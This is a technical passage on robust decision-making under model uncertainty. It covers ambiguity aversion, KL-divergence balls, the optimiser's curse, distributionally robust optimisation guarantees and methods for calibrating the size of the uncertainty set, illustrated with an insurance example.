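This method measures how much more the person dislikes one source than the other. Doubt about the model could explain the gap, but so could suspicion that somebody has rigged the unknown urn, and the two cash amounts don't distinguish these explanations.

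For a KL ball, evidence from one source can at least rule out ordinary expected utility. QuantEcon plots the combinations of outcomes that a person likes equally, and under constraint preferences these curves have a kink where the outcomes are equal. Because of this kink, Anna, whose ball has radius 0.1, takes exactly full cover over a wide range of prices. Someone with a smooth, concave utility function would do so only at the actuarially fair price of 1. But a person who trusts P0 and likes to measure risk by EVaR would make the same choices as Anna, so a kink doesn't prove that someone doubts P0.

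### Doubting the weights and doubting the models

Multiplier preferences with a single P0 don't distinguish between the ways in which P0 might be wrong. Later work separates ambiguity about which model is right from the fear that none of them is. The example of the two engineers, who estimate the loss probability at 0.1 and 0.3, shows how much this distinction matters. If each estimate has a weight of one half, a loss costs 10, and λ = 10 wherever there is a penalty, going uninsured has the following values, stated as losses.

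| What the decision maker doubts | Value of going uninsured |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 |
| The weights, with a KL penalty | 2.05 |
| The weights, with no penalty | 3.00 |
| Each engineer's model, with a KL penalty | 2.87 |
| The weights and the models, with the same KL penalty | 2.95 |
| The weights with no penalty, and the models with a KL penalty | 4.16 |

In Hansen and Sargent's framework, doubts about the weights and doubts about the models have separate penalty parameters. If the two parameters are equal, the result is the same as blending the engineers into one model with a loss probability of 0.2 and applying a single penalty to it. Hansen and Sargent find equal parameters too restrictive for many problems. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, show how to scale the two parameters separately so that both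 kinds of doubt keep their effect in a limiting economy.

The highest value in the table, 4.16, comes from the criterion in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (2020), for which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues later provided axioms. It penalizes each model for its divergence from the nearest structured model, so a model counts as implausible only if it is far from both engineers' models. An ordinary maxmin decision maker, who arrives at 3.00, may know that both engineers could be wrong, but she doesn't act on that knowledge, so Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call her misspecification neutral.

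Their axioms describe two preferences. The first is a cautious private judgement, which ranks one option above another only if it does better under every structured model, after a KL penalty for that model's own errors. With λ = 10, going uninsured scores 1.59 for the first engineer and 4.16 for the second. This judgement therefore favours insurance if it costs 1 and going without if it costs 5. At a price of 2 the engineers disagree, so the judgement doesn't rank the options. The decision maker must still choose, and her second preference does so by the worse of the two scores, which means buying insurance. Pessimism about ambiguity is thus a rule for settling cases that her private judgement leaves open. That is a more modest claim than saying that the engineer with the worse score is right, but it doesn't explain why she should settle those cases cautiously.

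*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) keeps the weights and penalizes only each model's own errors, as in the 2.87 entry. Its sure-thing principle is also weaker. It covers bets on which process generates the data, such as the composition of an urn, and bets on the outcome once that process is revealed, but not bets that mix the two.

His main change is to let the fear of misspecification depend on how well the models have explained past data. He wants an agent to do at least as well in the long run as the best available guarantee, even if all her models are wrong, and to have no long-run regret if one of them is right. Expected utility can fail the first requirement, because an agent who never doubts her models may earn less on average than a safe option would have given her. A fixed λ can fail the second. At λ = 5, a decision maker pays 2 for insurance against an expected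 loss of 1, and she keeps paying it even after a million records have confirmed the loss probability of 0.1.

Lanzani proves that an agent has both properties only if she adjusts her fear according to a likelihood-ratio test of her models. If her models are wrong and her behaviour converges, it converges to a best choice under a KL penalty whose strength is set by how well her best model fits. Agents who overreact to a poor fit end up using maxmin, and those who underreact end up maximising expected utility.

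He finds some support in a study of complicated tax schedules by Rees-Jones and Taubinsky. About 40% of people had beliefs that matched a simple linear tax schedule, but 20% fewer acted on it, as one would expect if people hedge against a model they don't fully trust. For justifying pessimism, though, the two long-run properties matter more than the fit to behaviour, because they give a reason to choose one value of λ over another, while Strzalecki's axioms allow any value.

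### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that the choices people typically make in Ellsberg's experiments are errors, and that theorists should not rewrite the axioms to accommodate them. They borrow a test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, two founders of the literature they criticise. By this test, a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after somebody explains its implications.

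Their clearest example uses the three-colour urn, with prizes of 10. The player first decides whether to pay 3 to make yellow a winning colour. She then learns whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, she bets on black or red. She is a maxmin player who knows that black has probability one third and allows red any probability from 0 to two thirds. Judged in advance, her four plans have these values:

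| | Then bet on black | Then bet on red |
|---|---|---|
| Don't pay | 3.33 | 0 |
| Pay 3 | 0.33 | 3.67 |

If she sticks to the best plan for each case, she bets on red after paying and on black after not paying. Yet once she knows that the ball isn't yellow, the two cases differ only in the 3 that she has already spent and can't recover. Economics teachers train students to ignore such sunk costs. She can keep the cost from affecting her bet by changing her plan when she hears the news, but then she may be willing to pay not to hear it.

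Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that people avoid bets with unknown odds because they misapply a sensible habit. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers you a bet on an urn with hidden contents may have filled it to his own advantage, so it is reasonable to be wary. In an experiment nobody is manipulating the odds, and the same habit leads them to choose badly.

The published version, *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, appeared in 2009 in a special issue of *Economics and Philosophy* with several replies. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler replied with "Is it Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?" Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that the literature has not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to ambiguity. He proposes that a rational person should aim for robustness instead of avoiding ambiguity. He argues that robust choices depend on which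 options are available and may therefore legitimately break the usual rules of consistency. In their *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede that Bayesian methods don't specify what makes a belief reasonable or how to form one. This is their opponents' strongest point, since someone with twenty records and no agreed prior has exactly that problem.

Multiplier preferences can explain Ellsberg's three-colour choices or escape the sunk-cost argument, but not both. If the states are colours, the sure-thing principle holds between them, so the player bets on the same colour whether or not she has paid, but she doesn't make Ellsberg's choices. If the states are compositions of the urn, she makes those choices, and the sunk-cost argument applies to her.

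### The prior behind the worst case

In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, a 2001 article on monetary policy, the macroeconomist Christopher Sims objects to worst-case methods on practical grounds. He treats them as shortcuts that a consumer choosing a washing machine may need, but argues that a central bank should meet a higher standard. A worst-case decision is typically also the best decision under some prior, and policymakers who never write that prior down may be acting on beliefs they would reject at once if they saw them.

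Ben insured 29% of the risk at a price of 2, and his worst model then gives a loss probability of 0.2. If the price fell to 1.5, he would insure 59%, and his worst model would give a loss probability of 0.15. These probabilities make no sense as beliefs about how often the equipment fails, because they change with the price of insurance, which contains no information about the equipment in this example.

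Hansen and Sargent reply that the worst-case prior is a device for finding a robust decision, and they expect it to depend on the utility function and the available options. They still recommend inspecting it, as does Sims, who sees worst-case calculations as a useful way to generate priors that people might otherwise overlook. Ben's 0.2 easily passes such an inspection, given two losses in twenty cases. The prior also offers some protection, because if the robust decision is the only best one under its worst-case prior, no other decision does at least as well under every model and better under some.

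Sims also warns that a worst-case decision maker can fall for a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money for certain. Suppose the player with λ = 1 holds two tickets on the unknown urn, one paying 1 if the ball is red and the other paying 1 if it is black, so that together they are sure to pay 1. Each is worth 0.38 to her on its own, so if she considers them one at a time, she will sell each for 0.4 and end up with 0.8. She avoids this loss if she values each sale together with everything else she holds, because selling the first ticket would lower the value of her holdings from 1 to 0.78. An organisation that applies a worst-case rule to each decision separately can lose money this way.

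Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, defends worst-case reasoning with a puzzle that involves no taste for or against ambiguity. A hiker wakes up in a dense forest, knowing that a straight road is exactly one mile away but not in which direction. If he walks a mile in any direction and then follows a circle around his starting point, he is sure to reach the road within 7.28 miles. The path with the shortest worst-case distance gets him there within about 6.40 miles. To minimise the average distance instead, he could assume that all directions are equally likely, but nothing he knows about how he turned in his sleep supports that assumption. Many people find it sensible to minimise the worst-case distance.

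The forest differs from most economic problems because its geometry determines which roads are possible. An economist has to choose P0 and a radius or a λ, and Barlevy accepts that theory fixes neither. He suggests limiting the arbitrariness by excluding models that past data would easily reject.

Sims's other complaint would apply even if the radius were chosen perfectly. He thought the robust-control studies of his time examined small uncertainties, such as the exact coefficients of an approximate model, while making firm assumptions about large ones. They ignored the risk of a deflationary spiral once interest rates are near zero, and their loss functions treated output above its normal level as just as harmful as output below it. A KL ball protects against errors in the probabilities but takes the loss function as given, so a central bank could guard against every model in the ball and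 still pursue the wrong objective.

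## Pessimism as a statistical guarantee against disappointment

The axioms won't persuade someone who is happy to bet on the unknown urn. The statistical defence of pessimism concerns forecasts, so it doesn't depend on her tastes. A decision maker who estimates costs from data, picks the option with the lowest estimate and budgets that amount will overspend on average. The statistical problem is to work out how much to add to the estimate so that she rarely overspends.

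### The optimiser's curse

In the background section, the better-looking of two equal options had a true expected loss 0.25 higher than its estimate on average. This is the optimiser's curse, and it gets worse with more options. Smith and Winkler consider three options that each have a true value of zero, with estimates that have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but picking the highest favours options whose errors happen to be large and positive, so the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten such options it averages 1.54, and with a hundred 2.51.

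The curse is weaker when the true values are far apart, because the best option is then usually chosen despite the errors. Smith and Winkler issued a correction in 2007 because a simulation error had affected some of their figures for this effect, but the corrected figures show the same pattern.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, 2026) examines a sample of 55 papers from the past decade of *Management Science*. All but two judged a new policy using a model estimated from data, a method prone to the winner's curse. The typical justifications were that the model was accurate, that the historical data came from random assignment, that the model family was correct, or that the sample had been split. Bastani proves that large spurious benefits can appear even when all of these conditions hold.

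One remedy is to shrink the estimates. Smith and Winkler recommend hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the options' true values as draws from a common distribution. Suppose the true values of the three options vary around zero with standard deviation 1, as the errors do. The highest estimate averages 1.20. Bayes' rule halves every estimate, so the highest now averages 0.60, which is also the average true value of the chosen option.

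Shrinking the estimates removes the disappointment on average if the prior is right, but about half of the choices still turn out worse than their shrunken estimates. Someone who has no credible prior, or who needs a budget they will seldom exceed, needs a different kind of guarantee.

### A search over all prediction rules

Van Parys and colleagues look for one that holds whatever the true distribution is. Let P be that distribution and let P0 be the observed frequencies in n independent records. A prediction rule takes a decision x and the frequencies P0, and returns a predicted expected loss c(x, P0). It can be any continuous function. The rule disappoints when

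E_P[L(x)] > c(x, P0).

The sample average is one such rule. It disappoints about half the time even in very large samples, because its errors are about equally likely to go either way. Adding any fixed positive margin makes the probability of disappointment fall exponentially as n grows. Van Parys and colleagues require it to fall at a rate of at least r, for every decision and every P:

limsup as n → ∞ of (1/n) × log P(disappointment) ≤ −r.

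Roughly, the probability must be at most exp(−rn).

Many rules pass this test, including one that always predicts the largest possible loss. Van Parys and colleagues therefore ask for the least conservative rule that passes, meaning one whose prediction is never higher than that of any other passing rule, for any decision or any observed frequencies. There is no obvious reason for such a rule to exist. One rule might predict less on some datasets and another on others, which is what usually happens in problems with many objectives. They prove that a single rule does win everywhere:

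c(x, P0) = maximum of E_Q[L(x)] over all Q with KL(P0||Q) ≤ r.

This is the worst case over a reverse KL ball whose radius is the required rate r. Van Parys and colleagues call the search a meta-optimisation problem, since it optimises over ways of turning data into an optimisation problem. They stress that they did not assume robustness at the start. They allowed rules of any form and stated the problem without ambiguity sets or KL divergence.

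### Sanov's theorem

KL divergence comes in through Sanov's theorem, which concerns samples whose frequencies differ from the true probabilities. For a set D of possible frequency lists (with a mild condition on its boundary), the theorem states that

P(P0 is in D) ≈ exp(−n × minimum of KL(P′||P) over P′ in D),

where ≈ means that the two sides have the same exponential rate. In words, the probability of an atypical sample falls exponentially with the sample size, and the member of D closest to the truth sets the rate.

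For finitely many outcomes, a counting argument explains the formula. Any one sequence of records with frequencies P′ has probability exp(n × sum of p′_i log p_i). At most exp(−n × sum of p′_i log p′_i) sequences have those frequencies. Multiplying the two gives at most exp(−n × KL(P′||P)). With d possible outcomes there are at most (n + 1)^d different frequency lists, so the probability of the whole set is at most

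(n + 1)^d × exp(−n × minimum of KL(P′||P) over P′ in D).

The first factor grows only polynomially, so it doesn't affect the rate.

The observed frequencies are the first argument of the divergence and the true distribution is the second. A decision maker knows the frequencies and must search over possible true distributions, so the nominal model P0 goes first. The theorem therefore yields the reverse ball rather than the KL ball used in most of the DRO literature.

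### Why no other rule does better

The first half of the proof shows that the reverse-ball rule passes the test. If the true P is in the ball, the maximum over the ball is at least E_P[L(x)], so the rule doesn't disappoint. Disappointment therefore requires KL(P0||P) > r, and by Sanov's theorem the probability of this falls exponentially at rate r or faster.

The second half shows that any rule that ever predicts less must fail. Let r be 0.1, and suppose that a rival rule predicts a loss of 2.5 in the insurance example when the observed loss frequency is 0.1. This prediction is too low if the true loss probability is 0.26, and the divergence of the observed frequencies from that truth is only 0.081. Because the rival's predictions vary continuously with the observed frequency, they are also too low for frequencies close to 0.1, which then occur with probability of roughly exp(−0.081n). The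 rival's probability of disappointment therefore falls more slowly than exp(−0.1n). The same argument works against any prediction below the reverse-ball worst case, because the ball always contains a model under which that prediction is too low.

The ordinary KL ball fails the test at every radius because it excludes outcomes missing from the data. After fifty records without a loss, it predicts a loss of zero, whereas the reverse ball with r = 0.1 predicts 0.95.

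In much of the earlier work on data-driven DRO, the ambiguity set was a confidence region, large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. Containing the true distribution is sufficient to prevent disappointment, but not necessary. When outcomes are continuous, as in the repair-cost example, the reverse ball never contains the true distribution. The guarantee can still hold, because the ball only has to contain some model whose expected loss is at least as high as the true expected loss. Van Parys and colleagues need a different proof for the first half in this case, but the rule remains optimal.

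### Five losses in fifty records

Suppose that fifty records contain five losses of 10 each, and the decision maker chooses r = 0.1. The observed loss frequency is 0.1, so the reverse ball again allows loss probabilities of up to 0.282. The predicted loss from going uninsured is 2.82, which exceeds the insurance cost of 2. In terms of likelihood, the ball contains every model for which the records are at most exp(5), or about 148, times as probable under a loss probability of 0.1 as under that model. The ratio reaches this limit at a loss probability of 0.282.

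The Chernoff bound gives the guarantee without a polynomial factor. If the true loss probability is q, the chance of an observed frequency at or below some a < q is at most exp(−n × KL(a||q)), where KL(a||q) is the divergence between two-outcome distributions with loss probabilities a and q. Disappointment occurs only if the observed frequency is below q and its divergence from q exceeds 0.1, so with n = 50 its probability is at most exp(−50 × 0.1) = exp(−5), or about 0.7%, for every q.

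No smaller bound would hold for every q. If q is just above 0.095, the rule disappoints only when there are no losses, which has probability 0.905^50, or exp(−5), about 0.67%. The probability can be lower for other values of q. For example, it is 0.17% if q is just above 0.282, where the rule disappoints with five losses or fewer.

These probabilities describe the rule before anyone has seen the data. They don't imply that, given five observed losses, the true expected loss has a 99.3% chance of being below 2.82, because that claim would need a prior.

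After five losses, the sample average predicts a loss of 1. If the true probability is 0.1, the sample average disappoints 43% of the time. A fixed margin above it would have to be about 2.2 to achieve the same rate as the reverse ball for every q. With that margin, the prediction would be 3.2 after five losses and 2.2 after none. The reverse ball predicts 2.82 and 0.95, adding less where the data are more informative.

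### Many outcomes and many decisions

Van Parys and colleagues prove that, with d possible outcomes and n records, the probability of disappointment is at most (n + 1)^d × exp(−rn). At r = 0.1, the bound for two outcomes and fifty records is 17.5, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound falls below 5% only after about 130 records with two outcomes, and about 680 with ten. There is no such bound for continuous outcomes.

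The poor numbers come partly from asking for too much. The bound covers every way in which the frequencies can be far from the truth, including those that make the predicted loss too high. A result of Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, avoids this for a single decision. They study revenues that can't be negative, but subtracting any loss from its known maximum gives such a revenue. If rn > 1, the probability of disappointment is then at most

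(e × rn × log n + e²) × exp(−rn),

where e is 2.718. At r = 0.1 this is 41% for fifty records and 0.6% for a hundred, however many outcomes there are.

The optimiser's curse, though, arises from choosing among decisions. The first half of the proof deals with this when there are finitely many outcomes. If the true P is in the ball, the rule's prediction is high enough for every decision, including the one chosen using the data. The bound with (n + 1)^d therefore applies to the chosen decision too, and Van Parys and colleagues prove that the rule and the decision it selects are jointly optimal. The newer bound covers only a decision fixed in advance, so extending it to the chosen decision requires multiplying the probability by the number of options. With twenty options and a hundred records, the resulting bound is about 12%.

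For continuous outcomes, Van Parys and colleagues could not prove that the selected decision meets the requirement exactly. It does meet the requirement if the decision maker adds a positive constant to the predictions. The constant can be as small as the decision maker likes, so adding it makes little practical difference.

### Heavy-tailed revenues

The reverse ball gives an infinite worst case for an unbounded loss, so the theorem seems to exclude heavy tails. Van Parys and Zwart extend it to the case where only the good outcomes are unbounded. Their decision maker estimates the mean μ of a revenue that is never negative but occasionally enormous. Disappointment now means an estimate above μ, and its probability should be at most about exp(−rn), where r may shrink as n grows. The worst unseen outcome is zero revenue, so the worst case is always finite.

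Subtracting a fixed margin from the sample mean doesn't work here. A single revenue of n times the margin raises the mean by that margin, and heavy tails make such outliers too common. In Van Parys and Zwart's numerical example, the chance of a revenue above u is 1/u³ for u ≥ 1, so the mean μ is 1.5. They compare a margin of 0.096 with a reverse KL ball of radius 0.011, which has the same long-run bias. By their formulas, the sample mean minus the margin exceeds μ in about one in 3,600 samples of 2,000 records, compared with fewer than one in seven million for the KL estimate.

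A Wasserstein ball has the same weakness. With the ordinary distance as the transport cost, it also just subtracts a fixed amount from the sample mean, stopping at zero. Van Parys and Zwart show that other continuous, convex transport costs don't fix the problem.

A variance penalty errs in the opposite direction. It estimates the mean by the sample mean minus √(2r) sample standard deviations, and an outlier raises the standard deviation so much that the estimate falls. The table shows this effect, with r = 0.05, in a made-up sample of a hundred revenues, all equal to 1 until one changes to 101.

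| Estimate of mean revenue | All 100 revenues are 1 | One revenue is 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Wasserstein, radius 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Variance penalty | 1.00 | −1.15 |
| Total variation, radius √(r/2) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Reverse KL | 0.95 | 1.00 |

One very good result makes the variance-penalised estimate negative, even though revenue can't be negative. The same result slightly raises the reverse KL estimate. A total variation ball also avoids this problem because it can discard the outlier altogether, but it contains the reverse KL ball, so its estimate is always at least as pessimistic.

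Truncating large revenues before averaging also works, with a suitable margin. But to choose the cut-off, the analyst has to know an upper bound on a moment of the distribution, such as the mean squared revenue. The KL estimate requires only the data and r.

Van Parys and Zwart prove that the KL estimate meets the requirement as long as rn grows faster than log log n. They also prove a version of the optimality theorem. When the actual revenue has a tail like a power law, any other estimator with the same guarantee for all non-negative revenues gives, with probability approaching one, an estimate no higher than the KL estimate at a slightly smaller radius.

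An estimator could avoid overestimating μ just by being absurdly low, so the analysis also bounds the chance of underestimating μ by more than a fixed amount. For the KL estimate with r shrinking to zero, this chance falls exponentially in n, at least as fast as for the plain sample mean. For the variance penalty, it can fall as slowly as a power of n.

These results help a firm whose profits depend on a few big successes, but not an insurer that faces rare, enormous losses. For revenues with heavy tails in both directions, Van Parys and Zwart expect that the analyst would at least have to assume a finite moment of some order above one.

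### Independence, shift and the choice of rate

The guarantee depends on the number of independent records. Suppose the fifty records come from ten sites over five years, and each site either has a loss every year or never has one. There are only ten independent records, so the bound on the probability of disappointment is exp(−1), or 37%, instead of 0.7%.

The approach can still work for dependent data if the analyst can model the dependence. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for data from sequential decisions, where each state depends on the previous one. A robust estimate of a policy's value is again the least conservative one whose disappointment decays at the required rate. *A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization* (2020) generalises the theorem to summaries of the data other than the observed frequencies. In both cases,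 the ambiguity set has to match how the data arise.

The theorem does not protect against distribution shift, because it compares the prediction with the expected loss under the distribution that generated the records. If the equipment ages and its loss probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the true expected loss becomes 3. With more records from before the change, the prediction converges to 2.82, so disappointment becomes almost certain. The radius r covers only sampling error. Someone who is also concerned about misspecification needs a further allowance, and the theorem does not determine its size.

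The optimality is also asymptotic. It concerns only the exponential rate at which the probability of disappointment falls as n grows, so a rule that disappoints a thousand times as often as another counts as equally safe if that factor stays fixed. With fifty records, a factor of a thousand matters far more than a small difference in rates.

A more basic objection is that rare disappointment doesn't guarantee good decisions. A decision maker who overestimates the loss of going uninsured is never disappointed, but she may waste money on insurance. With r = 0.1 and fifty records, the robust decision maker goes uninsured only if she sees at most two losses. If the true probability is 0.1, she buys insurance 89% of the time, and each purchase costs her 1 more than the expected loss it removes. Her regret, the expected loss beyond that of the best decision, averages 0.89, compared with about 0.01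 for someone who trusts the sample average. If the true probability is 0.25, her regret is almost zero and the other's is 0.13. Which of them does better overall depends on how plausible the two probabilities are, which the theorem by design doesn't take into account.

In *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation*, Yang and Yuan (2026) judge methods by regret. They report a 2026 theorem by Lam that, under suitable smoothness conditions, no alternative improves on plain optimisation of the sample average to first order. Their own results show where this conclusion fails. They let the true distribution be any member of a KL ball whose radius shrinks as 1/n, and study linear problems in which small errors in the estimated mean can cause very little regret. In one case with double-exponential tails, the worst-case regret of the sample average falls as 1/n,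 while truncating extreme observations first makes it fall as 1/n². Some protection against rare events can therefore help even when methods are judged by regret, though here it comes from truncation and not from a pessimistic forecast.

Finally, the decision maker must choose the rate r in advance, and a fixed r eventually gives more protection than anyone needs. After a million records with a loss frequency of 0.1, the predicted loss is still 2.82, and the bound on the probability of disappointment is exp(−100,000). If she instead keeps the bound at 0.7%, the radius shrinks as 5/n, and the predicted loss falls to 1.14 after 5,000 records.

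Bennouna and Van Parys (2021), in *Learning and Decision-Making with Data*, show that the best rule depends on how fast the probability of disappointment must fall. If it must fall faster than exponentially, the best rule is classical robust optimisation, which guards against the worst possible outcome. If it must fall exponentially, the KL rule is best. For slower rates, a variance penalty is optimal, though Van Parys and Zwart's results show that this doesn't hold for heavy-tailed revenues.

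## How large the ball should be

In the insurance example, cover at a price of 2 is worth buying only when the KL radius exceeds 0.044, so the choice of radius determines the decision. Hu and Hong concede that there may be no practical guidelines for this choice, at least when outcomes are continuous. Researchers have proposed several methods, which give radii from 0.03 to 3 for the previous section's fifty records with five losses.

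### Covering the true distribution

The oldest idea is to make the ball a confidence region, as in the previous section, large enough to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee then holds for every decision at once, including the one the robust method selects.

For K possible outcomes and n independent records, the radius comes from a standard limit theorem, which Yan, Zhou and Guo (2024), in *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model*, also use. As n grows, 2n times the divergence of the true distribution from the observed frequencies approaches a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The radius is therefore

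ρ = (95% quantile of chi-squared with K − 1 degrees of freedom) / (2n).

With two outcomes, the quantile is 3.84, so fifty records give a radius of 0.038. The worst loss probability in the KL ball is then 0.192, and the worst expected loss is 1.92, just under the price of insurance.

The formula is unreliable in small samples because every distribution in a KL ball around the data gives zero probability to outcomes missing from the data. If the true loss probability is 0.05, fifty records contain no loss 7.7% of the time. The ball then excludes the true distribution at any radius, so its coverage can't reach 95%. The radius also grows with the number of possible outcomes. With fifty records, it is 0.17 for ten outcomes and 1.23 for a hundred. At least half of the hundred outcomes must be missing from the fifty records, so the ball always excludes a true distribution that gives every outcome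 positive probability.

With continuous outcomes, such as the repair costs discussed earlier, the coverage is always zero. A Wasserstein ball can cover a continuous distribution, but the number of records needed rises steeply with the number of uncertain quantities, d. Kuhn and colleagues report that for d above 2, halving the radius takes about 2^d times as many records, or roughly a thousand times as many for ten quantities.

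### Covering only the expected loss

The decision maker only needs the ball to contain some distribution whose expected loss is at least as high as the true expected loss. This is weaker than requiring the ball to contain the true distribution. Owen's empirical likelihood method (1988) gives the radius for this weaker condition, using the reverse KL ball.

The small-ball formula from earlier explains the result. A ball of radius ρ reaches expected losses up to about m + √(2ρv), where m and v are the mean and variance of the loss in the data. To reach a true expected loss μ, the radius must be about (μ − m)²/(2v). Multiplying by 2n gives n(μ − m)²/v, the square of the error in the sample mean measured in standard errors. By the central limit theorem this approaches a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so

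ρ = (95% quantile of chi-squared with 1 degree of freedom) / (2n) = 1.92/n.

Kuhn and colleagues omit the 2 from the formula for the radius, which would double it. The radius no longer depends on the number of outcomes. With a hundred possible loss sizes and fifty records, it is still 0.038 instead of 1.23, and it is the same for continuous losses. Lam proved that, under regularity conditions, the same radius gives a valid confidence interval for the best achievable expected loss. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong extended this to other divergences. Van Parys and Zwart point out that these results need a finite variance.

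Substituting ρ = 1.92/n into m + √(2ρv) gives m + 1.96√(v/n), the upper end of the textbook 95% confidence interval. In small samples the ball also accounts for skewness. For five losses in fifty records, the textbook formula gives 1.83 and the reverse ball gives 2.03. That is slightly more than the price of insurance, so the decision maker buys it, whereas she would not if she used the KL ball with the same radius.

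The true expected loss should exceed the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval only 2.5% of the time, but with fifty records this can happen much more often. If the data contain no losses, the upper end corresponds to a loss probability of 0.0377. When the true probability is just above 0.0377, 14.7% of samples contain no losses, and the prediction is too low in all of them. The exponential-rate radius of 0.1 from the previous section kept the chance of predicting too low below 0.7% for every loss probability, but the predicted loss was 2.82.

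Kuhn and colleagues describe three regimes, due to Blanchet and Shapiro, that depend on how fast the safety margin shrinks as the sample size n grows. If the margin shrinks faster than 1/√n, it soon becomes negligible beside sampling error, and the robust method behaves like plain optimisation of the sample average. If it shrinks at exactly that rate, the method keeps a bias comparable to the sampling error. If it shrinks more slowly, the bias dominates. The margin of a KL ball varies with the square root of its radius, so a radius proportional to 1/n belongs to the middle regime and marks the boundary between the other two.

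### Borrowing the radius from a chance constraint

Engineers and risk managers often state a requirement as a chance constraint, which says that the loss may exceed a budget with probability at most β. Such constraints are hard to optimise because they are usually not convex. Nemirovski and Shapiro's Bernstein approximation replaces them with a stricter convex condition. Hu and Hong proved that this condition is the same as requiring the worst expected loss over a KL ball to stay within the budget, if

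ρ = log(1/β).

The proof compares the two formulas term by term, and the Chernoff bound that also underlies EVaR makes the approximation safe. The paper's table pairs β = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 with radii of 2.30, 3.00 and 4.61. Radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 correspond to β = 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22.

Hu and Hong consider this valuable for choosing a radius. But the formula is the same as the conversion between EVaR's level and its radius, which turned out to reflect doubt about a model poorly. β describes how often the decision maker will accept an overrun when P0 is right. The formula also doesn't depend on the sample size n, so it gives the same radius for fifty records as for fifty million.

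The stricter nominal limits that Hu and Hong calculated for failure probabilities are more useful for this purpose. They apply to value-at-risk too, because the worst-case value-at-risk over a KL ball is the nominal value-at-risk at a smaller tail probability. The radius equals the divergence between two-outcome distributions with the old and new tail probabilities, so we can also calculate the radius from a change in the limit. A bank that uses a 99% value-at-risk because it doesn't trust its model at 95% is guarding against the models in a KL ball of radius 0.041. People may find it easier to say how much they would tighten a limit than to name a radius.

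### Models that the data could not detect

Economists usually calibrate robustness by asking which alternatives a statistician could tell apart from the nominal model. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, contrast this with rational expectations, which assumes that people know the true model, as if they had seen an infinite history. Real people, like econometricians, have finite records. They can therefore reasonably fear models that they could not reject using those records, and ignore the rest.

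In the test, either P0 or an alternative Q generated the data, with equal prior probability, and a statistician picks whichever model makes the data more likely. The detection-error probability is the average of the probability of choosing Q when P0 is true and the probability of choosing P0 when Q is true. It is 0.5 when the models are identical and approaches zero as they become easy to distinguish. The analyst starts from a value of λ or ρ, finds the worst-case model, and computes this probability for the available sample size. The analyst then adjusts the parameter, repeating the calculation until the probability reaches a chosen threshold.

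When the worst model only shifts the mean of normally distributed shocks, there is an exact formula. A shift of g standard deviations has a divergence of g²/2 per observation, and the error probability is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −g√n/2. A threshold e therefore gives

ρ = 2z²/n,

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability e. For e = 0.2 this is 1.42/n. The empirical likelihood radius of 1.92/n corresponds to e = 0.16, so two quite different arguments lead to similar balls.

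Anderson and colleagues use the method to see how much of the reward for holding risky assets could come from doubt about the model. In their model g is also the extra return per unit of standard deviation that worried investors demand. For 200 quarters of data, they calculate:

| Extra return per unit of standard deviation, g | Divergence per quarter | Chernoff bound on the error | Detection-error probability |
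|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.0018 | 0.457 | 0.336 |
| 0.12 | 0.0072 | 0.349 | 0.198 |
| 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.184 | 0.079 |
| 0.30 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.017 |
| 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 0.002 |

(The divergences follow from g²/2.) Estimates from market data are about 0.25 per quarter. At a threshold of 0.2, fear of undetectable errors could explain about half of that. Anderson and colleagues conclude that this fear can account for a substantial fraction of the premium, but not all. They find similar figures in a model of households that save against changes in income.

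In the insurance example, we can compute the detection-error probability exactly. With fifty records, a statistician choosing between loss probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 picks 0.2 if there are at least eight losses. This choice is wrong 12% of the time when the truth is 0.1, and picking 0.1 is wrong 19% of the time when the truth is 0.2. The detection-error probability is the average of these rates, about 0.16. If we set the threshold for this probability at 0.2, the loss probability can be as high as 0.182. The radius is then 0.031 and the worst expected loss is 1.82, so the decision maker goes uninsured. With a threshold of 0.1, the loss probability can be as high as 0.233, the radius is 0.074, and the worst expected loss is 2.33, so she insures.

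The threshold is a convention. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015), which applies the method to government debt, follows earlier work in accepting any value of at least 0.2. Its calibration gives 0.313.

Calibrating λ in this way answers the objection that a fixed λ makes doubt grow with the stakes. For the risky option, a threshold of 0.2 gives λ = 14.4. If the loss doubles to 20, the same test gives λ = 28.8, and the worst-case probability of loss stays at 0.182. Anderson and colleagues make the same point about economies with different growth processes. The analyst should recalibrate λ for each environment if it represents distrust of a model, but keep it fixed if it represents a taste for safety.

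Their calibration tests only the worst-case model for a particular decision. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) instead sizes the neighbourhood so that no model in it has a detection-error probability below the threshold. The size depends on the number of records but not on their contents. The paper presents it as an interpretable yardstick for misspecification and does not claim to estimate how wrong the model is.

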